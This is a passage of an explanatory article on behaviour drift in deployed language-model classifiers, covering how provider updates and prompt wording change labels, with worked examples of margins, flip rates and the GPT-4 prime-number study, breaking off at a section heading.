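# Behaviour drift in deployed language-model classifiers: how small per-item shifts add up at high volume

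## Language-model classifiers and what it means for one to drift

A language-model classifier is a language model with a written instruction to give each item in a stream one of a fixed set of labels. The items may be comments under a news story, survey answers, or the replies of another AI system. Before large language models, a team had to collect labelled examples and train a separate model for each task. Now it can write a few sentences of instructions and send them with each item to a general-purpose model hosted by a provider such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

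This approach is cheap and quick to set up, but the provider can change the model or the system around it while the team's instructions stay the same, and some items may then get different labels. Behaviour drift is a lasting change of this kind. Most items will keep their old labels, and the overall shift can be tiny. But a classifier that handles a million items a day and mislabels one more item in every 500 produces 2,000 extra wrong labels daily.

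### From an instruction to a label

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, for example, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) tested several OpenAI models on a content moderation task, asking them to pick out hostile discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their simplest prompt gave the text of one discussion after this instruction: "Classify the GitHub discussion as 'toxic' or 'non-toxic'. Only reply with the label."

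Software joins the instruction and the item into a single piece of text, and the model splits that text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the whole text the model computes a long list of numbers, **h**. It also holds an equally long list of learned numbers, **w**ᵢ, for each token i in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives that token a score, sᵢ. If the vocabulary has V tokens, the probability that token i comes next is

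$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_V}}$$

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain this formula to social scientists as a very large logistic regression. A good instruction puts nearly all the probability on the tokens that begin the permitted labels. The system then takes the most probable token or samples one according to the probabilities, and the software records the resulting word as the label. Fang and colleagues warn that the most likely continuation may not be the correct label.

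This calculation contains no stored definition of toxicity that someone could look up. The short instruction doesn't say whether a polite sneer counts, but the model will still label it one way or the other. A model's *reading* of an instruction is the rule it in effect applies, as shown by its labels. Ma and colleagues also tried a longer instruction, which explained that toxic comments can contain curse words, sound condescending, or make people angry without any offensive word. Such detail leaves less room for rival readings but never eliminates it. Because the label depends on both the model and the instruction, Ma and colleagues treat the pair as the counterpart of a classifier trained for one task. A new model with an old instruction is therefore a different classifier.

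Researchers, like moderation teams, use language models to classify text. In the running example of Fang and colleagues, a model reads dialogues in which students set study goals, and scores how specific each goal is from 0 to 2. They describe the model as a measuring instrument, which is apt because a shift halfway through a study spoils the comparison between the two halves. Developers also use language models, known as "LLM judges", to grade the output of other models. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, had such judges score German–English shopping conversations for bias, toxicity and personalisation. If a judge drifts, the chatbot will seem to have improved or got worse when it hasn't changed.

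### Counting right and wrong labels

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 comments, 40 of them truly toxic, and flags 56 in total. These numbers are invented, but the share of toxic comments is realistic, since 41 of the 1,000 general online comments that Ma and colleagues sampled were toxic.

| | Truly toxic | Truly non-toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 936 | 944 |
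| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of items that truly belong to the class (here 40 of 1,000, or 4%). *Recall* is the share of those items that the classifier flags (32 of 40, or 80%). The *false positive rate* is the share of items outside the class that it flags (24 of 960, or 2.5%). *Precision* is the share of flagged items that truly belong to the class (32 of 56, or 57%). Overall accuracy is 96.8%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would score 96%.

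"Truly" here means according to whatever standard people have adopted, usually labels from human reviewers.

### The definition, and three things that look like drift

Behaviour drift is a lasting change over time in how a language-model classifier labels the same items under the same written instruction. Write pₜ(x) for the probability that the classifier flags item x at time t, with the instruction held fixed. Drift means that pₜ(x) has moved for at least some items and has stayed moved. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, offers a simple statistic for comparing one version of a system with the next:

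$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t gives for item x. In practice x comes from a fixed test set, so D is the share of test items whose outcome differs between the two versions.

D can exceed zero even when the classifier has not changed, because of run-to-run noise. If a classifier flags a comment with probability 0.9, two independent runs will disagree about it 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023, and also measured how often a single version gave a different answer when asked again. The rates were 2.8% and 7.0%, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites as the nearest published counterpart to its own test for false alarms. Without such a figure for its own classifier, a team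 that sees 3% of its labels change after an update cannot tell whether the update had any effect.

Data shift is a change in the incoming items while the classifier stays the same. Suppose an election brings more abuse and doubles the prevalence in the example to 8%. With recall and the false positive rate unchanged, the classifier flags 64 of the 80 toxic comments and 23 of the other 920, so flags per thousand comments rise from 56 to 87. Now suppose the classifier drifts instead. The comments stay the same, but a new model applies the instruction more broadly, and the false positive rate rises to 5.7%. The classifier flags the same 32 toxic comments and 55 of the other 960, which is also 87. A dashboard of flags per thousand would show the same jump in both cases, but precision rises to 74% in the election week and falls to 37% under drift, where most of the flags are wrong.

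The people using a classifier may also change their minds about what it should flag. If a forum decides to tolerate condescension, which it used to treat as toxic, its reviewers will start overturning flags and measured precision will drop, even though the classifier labels every comment just as it did before. The definition does not count this as drift. If the forum then rewrites its instruction, the resulting label changes are not drift either, because they are intended.

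Writers use "drift" in different senses. Kleinkop and colleagues use "judge drift" to mean a loss of agreement between a *fixed* judge and the people whose policy it should follow, caused by new user behaviour, new policies or a new mix of cases. In the terms used here, that is data shift or a changed standard. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) comes closer to the meaning used here, reserving "behavioral drift" for unintended changes that can violate an application's expectations. But under that definition, whether drift has occurred depends on what the provider intended and what the customer expected, and neither can be determined from the labels. It seems better to establish first whether the labels have changed, and then to argue about whether the change matters.

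### What can change under a constant instruction

A provider can change a model's weights, the learned numbers that training produces, by training the model further or replacing it with a new one. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists many other things that can change while the public name stays the same, including system prompts, safety classifiers, routing rules, tokenizers and the amount of computation the provider allows per request.

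Numerical precision is one of the less visible things that can change. Providers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory and time, which slightly alters every probability the model computes. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Together AI offered OpenAI's openly published gpt-oss-120b weights in a format called MXFP4, while its competitor Groq offered the same weights at a precision it does not disclose. A customer who moves from one host to the other may therefore get different labels from a model with the same name.

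Serving software is everything that carries a request to the model and the answer back. OpenAI attaches a "fingerprint" to responses so that customers can notice changes on its side, and it has told developers that it may update the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year. Serving software can also have faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces weeks of intermittently poor responses to infrastructure bugs. According to InfoQ (2025), one was a routing error that hit 16% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, and another was a server misconfiguration that affected the same model from August 25 to September 2. If a classifier's labels go into a permanent database, it makes sense to treat a nine-day fault like this as drift that later reversed, because the wrong labels remain after the repair, though a person chatting with the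 model probably wouldn't consider the fault lasting.

A language-model classifier can change when the provider alters the system prompt, which is standing text that precedes the user's request, or the reasoning settings, which govern how much intermediate working the model does before it answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes both kinds of change in the company's programming tool, Claude Code. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and on April 16 it added a system-prompt line that limited the length of replies. It reversed both changes after complaints and further tests. The changes also reached two related products but not the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model directly. A classifier built on the API would therefore not have been affected, but a team labelling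 items inside one of the affected products would have had a different classifier for some weeks, even though its own instructions had not changed.

### Pinned versions, aliases and retirement

Providers offer model names of two kinds: a *pinned version*, which is meant to always refer to the same model, and an *alias*, which the provider may point at newer models as they appear. All nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which pinned version each alias currently refers to. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in nineteen months.

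A model's name doesn't reliably show whether the model behind it can change. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias because it has no date, but Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes it as a fixed snapshot. Google tells customers that its "stable" models usually don't change and recommends them for most production use. One of these, gemini-3.7-flash, became generally available on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later, Google announced that it was automatically routing requests for that name to gemini-3.8-flash, so a classifier that called gemini-3.7-flash kept working but ran on a different model.

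Even when a pinned name still refers to the same model, the model's behaviour can change. Anthropic promises constant weights for the life of a name, but adds that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, separates "version drift", where the provider serves the same model differently, from "product drift", where the name comes to refer to another model or the provider withdraws the old one. Both can cause behaviour drift as defined here, and a customer often cannot tell from outputs alone which has happened. Facchini could not tell when a pinned OpenAI model showed a different pattern of bias a year later. None of the provider contracts in that study guarantees a stable model.

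Providers also retire models. OpenAI will shut down its gpt-5 and o3 models on December 11, 2026, and gpt-4.1 on January 14, 2027. It says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less, but it gave three months for gpt-4.1, and Facchini found no stated reason. A team that wants to run a classifier on a hosted model for several years will therefore have to change models at some point, even if it pins the version. It can avoid this by running an openly published model on its own machines, where it controls when anything changes. Upgrading its own software can still alter some labels, because seemingly minor differences in the computing environment can affect the output, as Fang and colleagues note.

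### Two hard cases

Does switching to a better model count as drift? When Ma and colleagues moved their detailed instruction from one OpenAI model to its successor, accuracy on general online comments rose from 86.1% to 93.8%, but 1.8% of the previously correct labels became wrong. In a thousand comments, that implies a little over 90 *positive flips* (wrong before, right after) and about 15 *negative flips* (right before, wrong after), for a total of more than 100 changed labels.

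Under the definition above, the switch counts as drift even if the new labels are better. Including improvements is useful because a chart of toxic comments per week will show a step on the day of the switch whether the new labels are better or worse. The new model also gets about 15 comments wrong, which matters to the people who wrote them even if the labels are better on average. *RADE* likewise does not treat a value above zero on its own statistic as a failure in itself, but uses it to identify the requests that need inspection. The team may well decide to keep the new model, but it still has to know that the labels before and after the switch came from different classifiers.

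The other case, a bare instruction to label discussions "toxic" or "non-toxic", is harder. Suppose the old model let condescension pass and the new one flags it. The same items have received different labels under the same instruction, so there is drift. But if nobody ever decided whether condescension counts as toxic, we can't yet say whether the new labels are errors. Those items can't be assigned to a column of the two-by-two table, so the change in the false positive rate can't be measured for them. Human labels will not always settle the question, because people may disagree too. Fang and colleagues give hate speech as a task on which annotators inevitably disagree, and they argue that where people reach only moderate agreement, it is unrealistic to expect a model to match them almost perfectly. They contrast this with scoring study goals, where a clear rubric enabled four expert annotators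 to reach agreement above 0.85.

In practice, the old model's interpretation of the instruction probably often becomes the policy. Reviewers get used to it, users learn what it allows, and the team may not ask whether condescension is toxic until after the model changes. The team can then measure exactly how many labels changed, but it can't tell how many of those changes are mistakes until it decides whether condescension is toxic, which the instruction left open.

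## How a changed reading of an instruction moves labels

### What a short instruction leaves open

The bare instruction "toxic or non-toxic" leaves other cases open besides condescension. "This function is garbage" attacks the code, not its writer. Some projects would delete the comment, while others would consider it an ordinary review. In such cases, the model uses whatever notion of toxicity it acquired in training.

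A model's reading of an instruction can differ a good deal from the human one. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked two Anthropic models the same question that crowd workers had answered about comments on news sites, with the same definitions. The crowd workers labelled 7.6% of the comments toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 22% toxic, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled 27% of a smaller sample toxic. Part of the gap came from the word "you", which was not part of the definitions. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

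A team can close some of the gap by writing a definition, since current models respond to definitions. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, collected competing published definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech, and had three models label the same texts under each. One text described dozens of nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike. All three models labelled it a protest under the 2021 edition of one research group's codebook but not under the 2024 edition, which leaves out strikes. Across the protest sample, switching editions changed between 10% and 20% of labels, depending on the model. If a team writes only the word "protest", the definition applied depends on the model, and a new model may apply a different one.

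### Margins and a uniform shift

A simple model shows how many labels change when a reading moves slightly. The formula in the previous section gives every token a score. If a classifier has two labels of one token each, and they hold nearly all the probability, then dividing one probability by the other cancels the denominators and leaves only the difference between the two scores:

$$m(x) = \ln\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = s_{\text{toxic}}(x) - s_{\text{non-toxic}}(x)$$

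An item's *margin* is the log-odds the classifier gives to "toxic". A margin of 0 means a 50% probability of "toxic", a margin of 3 means about 95%, and a margin of −3 means about 5%. A classifier that always takes the more probable label flags the item when the margin is above 0.

Now suppose an update adds the same small amount d to every margin. If d is positive, the items with margins between −d and 0 cross the line, and all other items keep their labels. Let F(m) be the share of items with margins below m, and f the density of margins, meaning the share of items per unit of margin. Then

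$$\text{flipped share} = F(0) - F(-d) \approx d \cdot f(0)$$

The number of labels that flip depends on the size of the shift and on how many items lie near the boundary between labels. Items far from the boundary keep their labels.

If the invented forum of the previous section were ten times larger, it would have 10,000 comments, 400 of them toxic, and the classifier would flag 320 of the toxic comments and 240 of the others. In this example, the density at the boundary is 0.02, so a band one unit wide would hold about 2% of comments, and an update shifts every margin by 0.1. Each comment's probability changes only slightly, for example from 50% to 52.5% or from 4.7% to 5.2%. But 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% of the comments gain a flag, which is 20 comments. If 15 of them are harmless, the false positive rate rises from 2.50% to 2.66% and recall rises from 80% to 81.25%. Accuracy falls by only 0.1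 percentage points, because the five new correct flags offset five of the 15 new mistakes.

A uniform shift can be interpreted as a change in the model's estimate of how common the class is. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an item is toxic are the log-odds for toxic comments in general plus a term for the evidence in that item. Changing the first term moves every item equally. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on models classifying German texts as human-written or AI-written, using the difference between the two answers' log probabilities as the margin. If the share of AI texts stated in the prompt rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal classifier would raise every margin by ln 16, or 2.77. Models with only pretraining moved by less, and most models trained further as assistants moved by more. Changing one sentence about base rates can thus move margins by more than 27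 times the shift in the example.

Other changes to a prompt also act largely like a uniform shift. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under system prompts with different priorities, and treated a refusal as a flag. They then separated two quantities with formulas from signal detection theory, where H is the share of unsafe requests refused, FA is the share of safe requests refused, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve:

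$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(FA)\right]$$

Discriminability (unrelated to the shift d) measures how far apart the safe and unsafe requests lie. The criterion measures where the threshold sits, and a uniform shift changes only the criterion. The type of system prompt explained 29% of the variance in the criterion that other factors left unexplained, compared with 8% for discriminability. The criterion averaged 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower under the refusing prompts in all 13 models. If discriminability stayed at 2.46, its average under the answering prompts, lowering the criterion from 0.553 to 0.302 would raise false refusals from 3.7% to 6.3% and correct refusals from 75% to 82%. Most of the evidence comes from ten open models, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1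 Pro each received only 28 to 30 requests.

### When the criteria change weight

A uniform shift never changes the order of items. If one comment looked more toxic than another before the update, it still does afterwards. But real instructions mix several criteria, and an update can change how much each one counts.

Suppose the old model in effect scores a comment for insult to a person, a, and harshness about code, h, each from 0 to 1, and computes m = 8a + h − 4. The new model computes m = 5a + 7h − 4. Two comments then fare as follows:

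| Comment | Insult (a) | Harshness (h) | Old margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you even read the docs?" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| "This function is garbage." | 0 | 1 | −3 | 3 |

The two comments have swapped labels. The second went from a confident "non-toxic", with a 5% probability of being toxic, to a confident "toxic", at 95%. A uniform shift in margin would have to exceed 3 to flip that label, and it would also flag every other comment with a margin above −3. The classifier flags one of the two comments in both cases, so counting flags would not reveal that both labels changed.

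The finding about "you" is a difference of this kind, between models and people. If Haiku merely had a lower threshold than the crowd, raising it until both flagged the same number of comments would remove most of the discrepancy. Yue and Vance made this adjustment for seven models, and each was still between 3.3 and 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment with at least four second-person words as one with none. A single crowd worker, judged against the majority of the others, flagged 10% of the first group and 6% of the second, a ratio below 2.

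Training can also change how a model ranks items under the same prompt. Laubrock compared six base models with their assistant versions on identical prompts and found that the further training lowered discriminability on the authorship question by 0.34 on average. Some models ended up below zero, meaning they rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, a reversal that changing the threshold cannot produce. On another task, judging whether statements containing "not" were true, the same kind of training corrected several base models' poor answers. Turning a base model into an assistant is a much larger change than a routine update, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how much an update would change a model's answers.

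### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, put both kinds of change into one equation and added a third. They studied models that grade research proposals, and write the score that version v gives to item x as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\left(w_v^{\top} z(x) + b_v\right)$$

Here z(x) is a list of assessments of the item, one per criterion, and w is the list of weights. The model multiplies each assessment by its weight, sums the products and adds an offset b. The function g converts the result into the reported score, and a higher result always gives a higher score. In the example above, z(x) is the pair (a, h), w changes from (8, 1) to (5, 7), and b stays at −4.

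| Change | What moves | What a team would see | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | the offset b | scores rise or fall, order intact | calibrate |
| Order | the balance of the weights w | items trade places | score the items again with the new version, or keep the old one |
| Resolution | the slope of g, which flattens | scores bunch together | do not use the new version |

Calibration works for an origin change because every old score corresponds to exactly one new score. A team can run both versions on a small set of known items and work out the conversion. If the classifier reports its probabilities, the team then moves the threshold by d. But many teams record only the label, so they have no threshold to move. They would have to reword the instruction and test whether the new wording cancels the shift.

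No conversion between old and new scores can undo a change in the items' order. Unless the new weights are a multiple of the old ones, two items can have the same old score but different new scores, because one rates higher on one criterion and lower on another. The old score alone therefore doesn't determine the new one. Zhang and Yang prove that when the weights change in this way, some pairs must swap places if the items are varied enough. The only way to find out which pairs swap is to run the new version on the items.

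Calibration can't correct a resolution change, because the scores no longer distinguish most items from each other. After one update to a Mistral model, 93% of the proposals received the same score, although the model still wrote specific comments on each. The nearest equivalent in a two-label classifier would be giving almost every item the same label.

The scheme assumes that both versions assess the criteria identically and differ only in how they combine them. A newer model might also detect sarcasm that its predecessor missed, which changes z(x) itself. Calibration couldn't undo the resulting label changes, so the remedy is again to rerun the items. A single update can also mix the three changes, and correcting the average score would then still leave individual items wrong.

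### Experiments that change the prompt

Outside researchers can't adjust a commercial model's weights, so many have made small changes to the prompt and counted the labels that changed. In an early example, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) ran 11 tasks, most of them choices between fixed labels such as "toxic" and "non-toxic", through OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They made 11,000 predictions under each of 24 variations of the prompt. Adding one space at the start or end changed more than 500 of GPT-3.5's answers, or about 4.5%, but accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.5% or 78.4%, a net loss of perhaps 10 to 20 correct answers. Requiring a particular output format changed at least 10% of predictions compared with leaving the format open. Salinas and Morstatter treated outputs at a sampling temperature of 0 as repeatable,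 so run-to-run noise may account for some of these changes.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed two measures for such experiments. The first, sensitivity, needs no correct answers. It takes an item x, averages the probability of each of C classes over many rewordings of the instruction, and computes how spread out the result is:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

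If all 30 rewordings give a comment the same label, its sensitivity is 0. If 27 give "toxic" and 3 give "non-toxic", the sensitivity is 0.47, and an even split gives 1. The second measure, consistency, compares two items whose true class is the same. If rewordings give "toxic" 90% of the time for one toxic comment and 60% for another, their consistency is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7. High consistency suggests that a bad wording affects the whole class similarly, so a better wording could help. When consistency is low, a rewording may correct the labels of some items and make others wrong.

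Errica and colleagues applied 30 rewordings to five datasets. For Llama 3 70B, average sensitivity ranged from 0.018 on sorting encyclopaedia entries by topic to 0.157 on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On the second task, adding detailed descriptions of the classes raised sensitivity to 0.213, while giving one worked example per class instead lowered it to 0.048. Even adding a grammatical article to the description of one class changed GPT-3.5's label for a question. Detail can settle open cases, as the protest codebook did, but it does not necessarily make a classifier less sensitive to wording.

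Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer an account of why two prompts with the same meaning can lead to different answers. Each layer of a model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, h. If two prompts give lists that differ by Δh, then for small differences the change in the log probability π of the next token obeys

$$\left|\Delta \log \pi\right| \lesssim \left\lVert \nabla_h \log \pi \right\rVert \cdot \left\lVert \Delta h \right\rVert$$

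The first factor on the right is how steeply the output responds to changes in h, and the second is the distance between the two prompts inside the model. Liu and Chu trained an image classifier for comparison, and over most of its layers, pictures of the same class moved closer together. In the language models, equivalent prompts moved further apart. In the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the distance between them grew from near 0 to about 70. Sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, which is better evidence that distance matters than the formula alone. The formula gives only an upper limit on the change, so the actual change can be small even when the limit is high, and the approximation behind it is doubtful at a distance of 70. A label also depends on the difference between two log probabilities, so it doesn't change if both shift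 by the same amount. Liu and Chu tested models of up to four billion parameters, far smaller than the commercial ones most teams use.

### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Some of the most alarming early figures on prompt sensitivity came from the scoring method. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates under the usual automatic scoring, but only 0.005 when another language model judged the answers. This suggests that the model's knowledge was stable across templates, but changes in wording can still matter for a classifier, because software that expects the single word "toxic" may reject or misfile a correct answer in another form. Stable accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Human annotators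 gave the answers from all 12 templates the same verdict, correct or incorrect, on only 73% of questions.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered exam questions without changing their meaning and recorded the largest loss of accuracy from each type of change. Padding a prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points for the small Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for GPT-5. Typos and similar damage to words lowered it by 6.5 points for Opus and 9.3 for GPT-5, much the same as for the open models. Paraphrasing lowered it by 0.4 points for Opus and 5.7 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning.

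The most relevant tests use contested labels, and newer models' answers on these still change with how the task is presented. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models, including GPT-5.4, label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions fixed and varied the layout of the task in 12 ways, such as sending tweets one at a time or in groups of six. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, median agreement was 0.91 between repeated runs of one layout and 0.76 between layouts. Grouping the tweets lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. Asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3 points, so a team that requests confidence scores to monitor its classifier may change the classifier's labels.

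Mamaev and colleagues also reworded definitions without changing their rules. This changed 1.4% to 2.2% of labels on hate speech and 5.6% to 12.0% on protest, with Gemma 4 31B at the low end and Claude Sonnet 5 at the high end. Their highest figure, 22.2% for Sonnet on fake news, is misleading because Sonnet received the texts in batches and gave whole batches a single label. When it labelled one batch of 50 again under the same prompt, every label changed. On assassination reports, repeat runs changed 12.2% of Sonnet's labels and rewording changed 12.1%, so the wording may have had no effect there.

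Sensitivity to formatting changes has probably fallen where the correct answer is clear. In 2024, Salinas and Morstatter found that larger models changed fewer answers. Where the boundaries of a class are disputed, rewording the instruction still changes roughly 1% to 10% of labels, even in models from 2026. These experiments use different tasks and methods, so we can't calculate a rate of improvement from them. Even 1% is a lot for a busy classifier, since it is several times the 0.2% in the worked example.

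### From a changed prompt to a changed model

All of these prompt experiments change the wording and hold the model fixed. Behaviour drift is the reverse, so the experiments are only a proxy for it. Rewording can show which items the current model labels by a thin margin, and those items are reasonable candidates to change label after an update. It can't show how far an update will move the margins or in which direction, because nobody knows how the effect of added spaces or paraphrases compares with the effect of a new model version.

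Rewording a prompt and changing the model may also have different kinds of effect. In the refusal experiment, system prompts mainly moved the criterion, while the choice of model strongly affected both the criterion and discriminability. That experiment compared models from different families, and successive versions of one model may differ less. Reiter and colleagues found that the share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 18.6% for GPT-5.4 to 39.8% for GPT-4o-mini, a much larger difference than any change of layout produced on average. Grouping tweets raised the share in three models and lowered it in four. A team that has measured how its current model responds to a rewording therefore can't assume that the next model will respond the same way.

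Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They kept prompts fixed while switching between versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3, then checked the outputs against requirements such as "produce skimmable outputs", some stated in the prompt and some not. The models often met unstated requirements anyway, with near-perfect results in 41.1% of cases. But when the model changed, compliance fell by more than 20 percentage points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The tasks were writing travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of code, so the figures don't carry over to classifiers, but the mechanism plausibly does. For example, an old model asked to label comments "toxic or non-toxic" may have labelled harsh criticism of code non-toxic only by default, and its successor may not do the same because the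 instruction doesn't specify how to label such criticism.

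## What model updates have done to classifications

### Negative and positive flips

After an update, a test set with known answers contains items that both versions label correctly, items that both get wrong, negative flips (only the old version is right) and positive flips (only the new one is). *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image recognition, defines the *negative flip rate* as a share of all N items:

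$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i,\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i\right)$$

Here yᵢ is the true label of item i, the ŷ terms are the two versions' labels, and the function **1** equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If PFR is the positive flip rate, counted the same way, then

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} = \text{PFR} - \text{NFR}$$

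Take the invented forum again, with 10,000 comments and an old model that gets 96.8% of them right. Suppose an update produces these results:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 9,560 | 120 | 9,680 |
| Old model wrong | 150 | 170 | 320 |
| Total | 9,710 | 290 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises to 97.1%, which is 30 more correct labels overall. But 120 comments that used to have the correct label now have the wrong one, so the negative flip rate is 1.2%, four times the change in accuracy.

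With only two labels, every changed label either corrects an error or introduces one. The negative flip rate is then half the difference between the share of changed labels and the gain in accuracy, which here is (2.7% − 0.3%) / 2 = 1.2%. With three or more labels, an item can also move from one wrong label to another. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) proposes counting those moves too, because people who have learned to work around a model's mistakes are unprepared for different ones.

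Published flip rates are hard to compare. The flip rate can never exceed the new model's error rate, which is 2.9% in the example, so a very accurate model always has a low flip rate. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides the flip rate by the new model's error rate. In the example this gives 120 / 290, so 41% of the new model's mistakes are ones the old model didn't make. Other researchers divide the number of flips by the number of items the old model got right. This barely changes the flip rate when the old model is 96.8% accurate, but doubles it when the old model is 50% accurate.

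### The prime-number test

The best-known study of changes between versions is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of its tasks, deciding whether a number is prime, is a two-label classification. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% to 2.4% over the three months, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The press reported these figures, and Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Getting Worse?* repeated them as if the researchers had tested the models many times on a single number, 17077.

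Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would get a perfect score by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite". When Normal Tech gave the models 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. Normal Tech concluded that neither version could do the task and that the update had changed the model's default guess without changing its ability.

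Chen and colleagues' revised paper adds 500 composite numbers to the 500 primes. On this balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50%, so the June GPT-4 did only slightly better than that.

The published figures allow a rough check of the critique. The revised paper reports enough detail to work out the June scores on primes and composites separately. The March composite score below assumes that GPT-4 again got 97.6% of the primes right. The last column is calculated for numbers drawn at random from the test's range, 1,000 to 20,000, where 11% are prime.

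| GPT-4 version | Primes right | Composites right | Accuracy, half primes | Accuracy, 11% primes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% | 73% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% | 89% |

If "prime" counts as a flag, the signal detection formulas from the previous section give a criterion of −0.7 in March and 2.4 in June, a very large shift towards "composite". Discriminability also fell, from 2.5 to 0.9, although the June value is shaky because it depends on a single composite number that the model called prime. So the critique was right about the default answer, but the model also seems to have lost some ability to tell primes from composites.

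The March version may not have been very good at recognizing composites. Normal Tech had left out composites with a factor below 30, but Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in the range. About two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5, which is close to the 70% that the March version apparently got right. In one of its printed answers, it rules out 16450 as a prime because it is even, and in another it wrongly states that 4323 is not divisible by 3. The June version mostly skipped the working, even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and its replies averaged 4 characters, down from 638 in March. When Chen and colleagues left out the request for step-by-step reasoning, the March version scored only 59.6%.

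The same update lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 95 points on a test made only of primes and by 33 points on a balanced one, but would have raised it by about 16 points on random numbers. A change in the default answer helps or hurts depending on how common each class is. Normal Tech fairly distinguishes between what a model can do and what it does with a given prompt, but a classifier with a fixed prompt depends only on the second.

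On some of the other tasks, accuracy changed much less than the answers did. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions were negative flips. GPT-3.5 lost 0.8 points and changed 27.9% of its answers. Run-to-run noise accounts for some of that, but probably not most of it. In the opinion survey mentioned earlier, where the run-to-run rates were 2.8% and 7.0%, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June.

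### Toxic comments under five OpenAI models

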